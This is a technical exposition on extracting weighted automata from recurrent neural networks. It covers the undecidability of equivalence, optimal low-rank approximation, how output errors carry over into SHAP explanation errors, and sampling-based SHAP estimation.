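Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the network. Okudono and colleagues fit a regression from the network's hidden state to the WA's state vector, but they use it only to search for counterexamples. Their test of whether two state vectors are close also weights the difference at each state by the square of that state's final weight. In the letter counter, state 1 has final weight 0, so the test treats (1, 0) and (5, 0) as the same, even though after one more a the first vector gives 1 and the second gives 5.

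Even a perfect regression from the network's hidden states to the WA's state vectors would be only weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. If a recurrent network and a smallest WA agree on every string, the hidden state determines the network's outputs on all continuations, and these outputs determine the WA's state vector. Some function from hidden states to state vectors must therefore exist, whatever the network's mechanism. A simple function, such as a linear one, is better evidence. Even stronger evidence would come from changing the hidden state, as Balcells and colleagues did in their work on belief states, and checking whether the later outputs change as the WA predicts.

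### What a program can decide about agreement

Ideally, a program would check output agreement by taking a network and a WA and reporting whether they are equivalent. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no such program exists for language models with one recurrent layer, ReLU units and rational weights, even if the automaton is a PDFA with a single state.

The proof uses the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. The PDFA reads strings of a's and stops with probability 1/2 at each step. The network simulates the program, one step per letter, and has a unit that stays at 0 until the program halts. While that unit is 0, the network also stops with probability 1/2, but if the program halts, the network's probabilities change. The network is therefore equivalent to the PDFA exactly when the program runs forever.

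It follows that no program can compute any distance between such networks and automata, because a distance is zero exactly when the two models are equivalent. Equivalence becomes decidable when only strings of up to m symbols are considered, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that checking it is then EXP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. This result assumes that m is written in binary, so that a limit of a billion symbols takes only 30 digits.

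If a network's probabilities over all finite strings sum to 1, a program can decide whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the network and a probabilistic automaton. This holds for any computable activation function. The program compares the two probabilities for one string after another until each model has assigned a total probability of at least 1 − c to the strings checked. No remaining string can have a probability above c in either model, so none can differ by more than c.

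Chen and colleagues proved that no program can decide for every ReLU network whether it meets this condition. An Elman network with tanh units always meets it. Its hidden state is bounded, so the probability of the end symbol never falls below some fixed positive value, and very long strings become very unlikely.

The procedure can still take far too long. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the 20-letter strings from {a, b}, the procedure must check about a million strings to cover 99 percent of it. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the problem is NP-hard when the strings have a length limit, and they argue that this also applies to LSTMs and to networks with limited numerical precision. The network in their proof ignores its input and computes the same function as a one-state automaton. The hardness therefore comes from the probabilistic automaton, and a simpler network would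 not remove it.

### Functions that no automaton can match

We know in advance that some networks have no equivalent WA. One example is a network that computes the parentheses function of Okudono and colleagues, which assigns 1 − (1/2)^N to balanced strings of depth N and 0 to all other strings. This function has infinite rank, so no WA can compute it.

A short argument gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose a WA's error is bounded, and consider its Hankel rows for the prefixes "(", "((", "(((", and so on. These rows have bounded entries and lie in a finite-dimensional space, so some of them must be almost identical. The WA therefore gives almost the same outputs after i opening parentheses as after j, for two different large numbers i and j. If i closing parentheses follow, the correct values are almost 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so one of the two outputs must be wrong by almost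 1/2.

Therefore, no WA can have a worst-case error below 1/2. A WA that outputs 1/2 for every string has a worst-case error of exactly 1/2, even though it encodes nothing about parentheses. By this measure, a large automaton that handles the first hundred levels correctly is no better.

If the strings have a maximum length, however, any function has an exact WA, although it may need an enormous number of states. For nesting depth, a deterministic WA can store the current depth and the greatest depth so far. With a limit of ten levels, this takes 66 states, and the WA is exact on all strings of up to 21 symbols. Anyone claiming fidelity should therefore state which string lengths the claim covers.

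### The best automaton of a given size

Given a function and a number of states k, approximate minimization looks for the k-state WA with the smallest error. The error is the spectral norm of the difference between the Hankel matrices of the function and the WA, which is the most that this difference can stretch a unit vector. No matrix of rank k has an error below σ_k, the first singular value that a rank-k approximation leaves out. Truncating the singular value decomposition achieves this minimum, but the result is usually not a Hankel matrix.

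*Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Its best rank-2 approximation has rows (1, 2, 3), (2.5, 2, 1.5) and (2.5, 2, 1.5). If the rows and columns stand for the empty string, a and aa, the approximation gives the string "a" two values, 2 and 2.5, which no automaton can do.

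Adamyan, Arov and Krein proved in 1971 that for infinite Hankel matrices of the one-letter kind, this restriction does not increase the smallest achievable error, because some Hankel matrix of rank k has an error of exactly σ_k. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata*, which expands *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (2021), turns their theorem into an algorithm that finds the best k-state WA in time cubic in the number of states. The original WA must have a one-letter alphabet and a transition matrix whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in absolute value. If we square the difference between the two automata's outputs on each string, add up the squares and take the square root, the result is also at most σ_k, so the outputs differ by at most σ_k on any string.

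One of the paper's examples is a two-state WA that generates only strings of even length. Its singular values are 0.8 and 0.2. The paper's formulas give the best one-state WA, which we can compare with the one we get by dropping the second state.

| | Original | Best one-state WA | Second state dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |
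| aaaa | 0.0469 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral error | | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| Root of the summed squares | | 0.200 | 0.194 |

Which one-state WA is better depends on the norm. Both mislead a reader by giving probability only to the empty string, although the original generates a longer string a quarter of the time.

In 2021, Lacroce and colleagues extended the method to one-letter language models that aren't automata, such as neural networks. Their algorithm queries the network on strings of up to n letters and treats longer strings as having probability zero. The spectral error is then at most σ_k plus twice the probability that the network generates a longer string. An analyst can't compute σ_k for the infinite matrix, but the proof also gives a computable bound, which is the corresponding singular value of the finite table plus the probability of a longer string.

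Fidelity requires this kind of guarantee, but a language model with a one-letter alphabet only predicts when a string ends. Its SHAP values are also all zero, because the only letter that can fill a hidden position is the one that was already there.

With two or more letters, the order of the symbols matters and the classical theorem no longer applies. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2022), in *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case*, restate the problem so that a newer version of the theorem covers it. That version shows that a best approximation exists but not how to construct it, which they left as an open problem. For any alphabet, one can still drop states from a singular value automaton, and Balle and colleagues proved bounds on the resulting error. But this procedure starts from a WA, so the bounds don't cover the distance between that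 WA and a network.

Agarwal and colleagues do state such a bound for any alphabet. If the low-rank table is within η of the network's table, the WA's error on any string of up to θ symbols should be at most η times a factor that depends only on θ, the size of the alphabet and the number of states. Their proof is a sketch, and a small example shows that the bound is false. Suppose a model generates the empty string and "a" with probability 0.0001 each, and "aaa" otherwise. With θ = 1 and one state, η is about 0.00006, and the procedure returns this WA:

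| String | Model | Extracted WA |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| a | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| aa | 0 | 342 |

Reducing the two small probabilities further shrinks η but leaves the error on "a" at about 0.2, so no fixed multiple of η can bound the error. The formula for the transition weight uses a second table, which includes the value of "aaa", and divides by the singular value of the first table, about 0.00016. A correct bound would have to involve both the second table and this singular value.

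### From output errors to SHAP errors

Suppose, however, that someone has proved that a WA and a network differ by at most ε on every string of a given length. Their interventional SHAP values on any string of that length then differ by at most 2ε. The proof takes three steps:

1. The expected output v(S), with the symbols at the positions in S known, is an average of outputs. Each output differs by at most ε between the models, so v(S) does too.
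2. Revealing position i changes the expected output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Both terms can be off by ε in opposite directions, so this change differs by at most 2ε.
3. A SHAP value is a weighted average of such changes, with weights that sum to 1. It therefore also differs by at most 2ε.

The same proof bounds the error by 2ε for conditional and baseline SHAP, and no smaller multiple of ε is enough in general. For a one-letter string, if the WA's output is too high by ε on the input and too low by ε on the reference string, the baseline SHAP value is too high by exactly 2ε.

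The bound is less useful for long strings. If a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the SHAP values on a string of 50 symbols add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.02. A WA that is within 0.01 of the network everywhere can therefore have SHAP errors as large as a typical value. The gap between two positions' SHAP values is also a weighted average of differences between two expected outputs, so the WA's error in that gap is at most 2ε too. An analyst can therefore be sure which position has the higher SHAP value in the network only if the WA's values for them differ by more than 2ε.

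Published extraction results don't give ε, a bound on how much the automaton's output can differ from the network's. Okudono and colleagues search for strings on which the two models differ by 0.05 or more, but their search can miss some. Even if it couldn't miss any, it would only guarantee that the automaton's SHAP values are within 0.1 of the network's.

The bound also applies only to scores, not to the decisions made by thresholding them. If the network gives 0.501, the WA gives 0.499 and the threshold is 0.5, the scores differ by 0.002, but the decisions, coded as 0 or 1, differ by 1.

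### Why a small average error is not enough

Researchers usually measure a surrogate's average error on test strings, which may say nothing about its SHAP values. Suppose the only inputs are "aa" and "bb", each with probability 1/2. The network outputs 1 if the first letter is a, and the WA outputs 1 if the second letter is a. They agree on both inputs, so the average error is zero. But on "aa", the interventional SHAP values are:

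| | First a | Second a |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1/2 | 0 |
| WA | 0 | 1/2 |

The WA credits exactly the wrong letter. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the models on the mixed strings "ab" and "ba", where they disagree.

One of the experiments by Okudono and colleagues has the same structure. They trained networks on strings in which all copies of a letter are adjacent, so "aab" and "bba" were allowed but "aba" was not. Combining parts of two allowed strings can produce an excluded one: the first letter of "aab" followed by the last two of "bba" gives "aba". They describe the networks' behavior on excluded strings as "unexpected", and they measured the WAs' errors only on allowed strings.

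Conditional SHAP avoids this problem because it considers only strings that can occur. In the example with "aa" and "bb", it gives each letter 1/4 in both models. But computing the expected output given some known symbols requires dividing by their probability p, so an average error of δ can become an error of δ/p. This weakness matters for the 2024 theorem of Marzouk and de la Higuera, which concerns the conditional form.

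For example, suppose inputs are strings of 20 random letters from {a, b}. A WA could be wrong by 1 on every string that begins with one particular sequence of ten letters and correct on all others. Its average error would be less than 0.001, but its expected output given those ten letters would be off by 1.

An average error can bound the error in an explanation if the researcher measures it on the strings used to compute that explanation. For interventional SHAP, these are the mixed strings. If the models differ by δ on average over the mixed strings for one position, both with and without its symbol, the WA's SHAP value for that position differs from the network's by at most 2δ. But measuring δ requires running the network on those strings, and the same runs can estimate the network's SHAP value without a WA.

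### Sampling the network directly

We can estimate the interventional SHAP value of position i by repeated sampling. Each repetition uses a random ordering of the positions and a random input. We keep the original symbols at the positions that come before i in that ordering and take the rest from the random input. We then run the network on this string twice, once with the original symbol at position i and once with the random one. The difference between the two outputs, averaged over many repetitions, approaches the SHAP value.

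If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the average of N differences is off by t or more:

probability of an error of at least t ≤ 2 · e^(−N·t²/2)

For an error of 0.01 with a 5 percent probability of exceeding it, N is about 74,000 pairs, which takes 148,000 runs of the network. N doesn't depend on the length of the string, the size of the alphabet or the kind of network, so the method works for transformers too. This estimate is conservative, and about 400 pairs are usually enough if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1.

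Sampling is the better way to estimate a single SHAP value because it needs no surrogate and its error bound applies to the network. A WA's SHAP value is exact for the WA, but matching sampling's accuracy for the network would require a proof that ε is at most 0.005.

The comparison is closer when the analyst needs many explanations. The spectral extraction described earlier, with 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and 20 symbols, fills 13.4 million cells, which takes about as many network runs as 90 SHAP values at the cautious figure. Once the WA exists, further SHAP values require no network runs. High accuracy also requires many more sampling runs, since reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many.

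### When the surrogate still helps

An analyst can also combine the two methods. SHAP values are additive, so the network's SHAP value equals the WA's plus that of the difference between the models. The analyst can compute the WA's part exactly and sample only the difference. If the WA matches the network well, the sampled numbers are small and their average converges quickly. Reducing their standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.03 cuts the number of pairs needed for an error of 0.01 from about 3,500 to about 35. With so few samples, however, the analyst could miss rare strings on which the models differ a lot.

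With this method, a poor WA slows the calculation but doesn't bias the answer, so the user doesn't need proof that the WA closely matches the network. The WA can also be too large to read.

Surrogates are also useful for finding rare strings. If one string in a billion makes a network reveal a password, random sampling will almost certainly miss it. An analyst can instead search the WA for strings that should have this effect and run the network on each one, which shows whether it works even if the WA is inaccurate elsewhere. Showing that no such string exists is much harder, because the search must cover every string and someone must have proved a limit on how much the two models differ.
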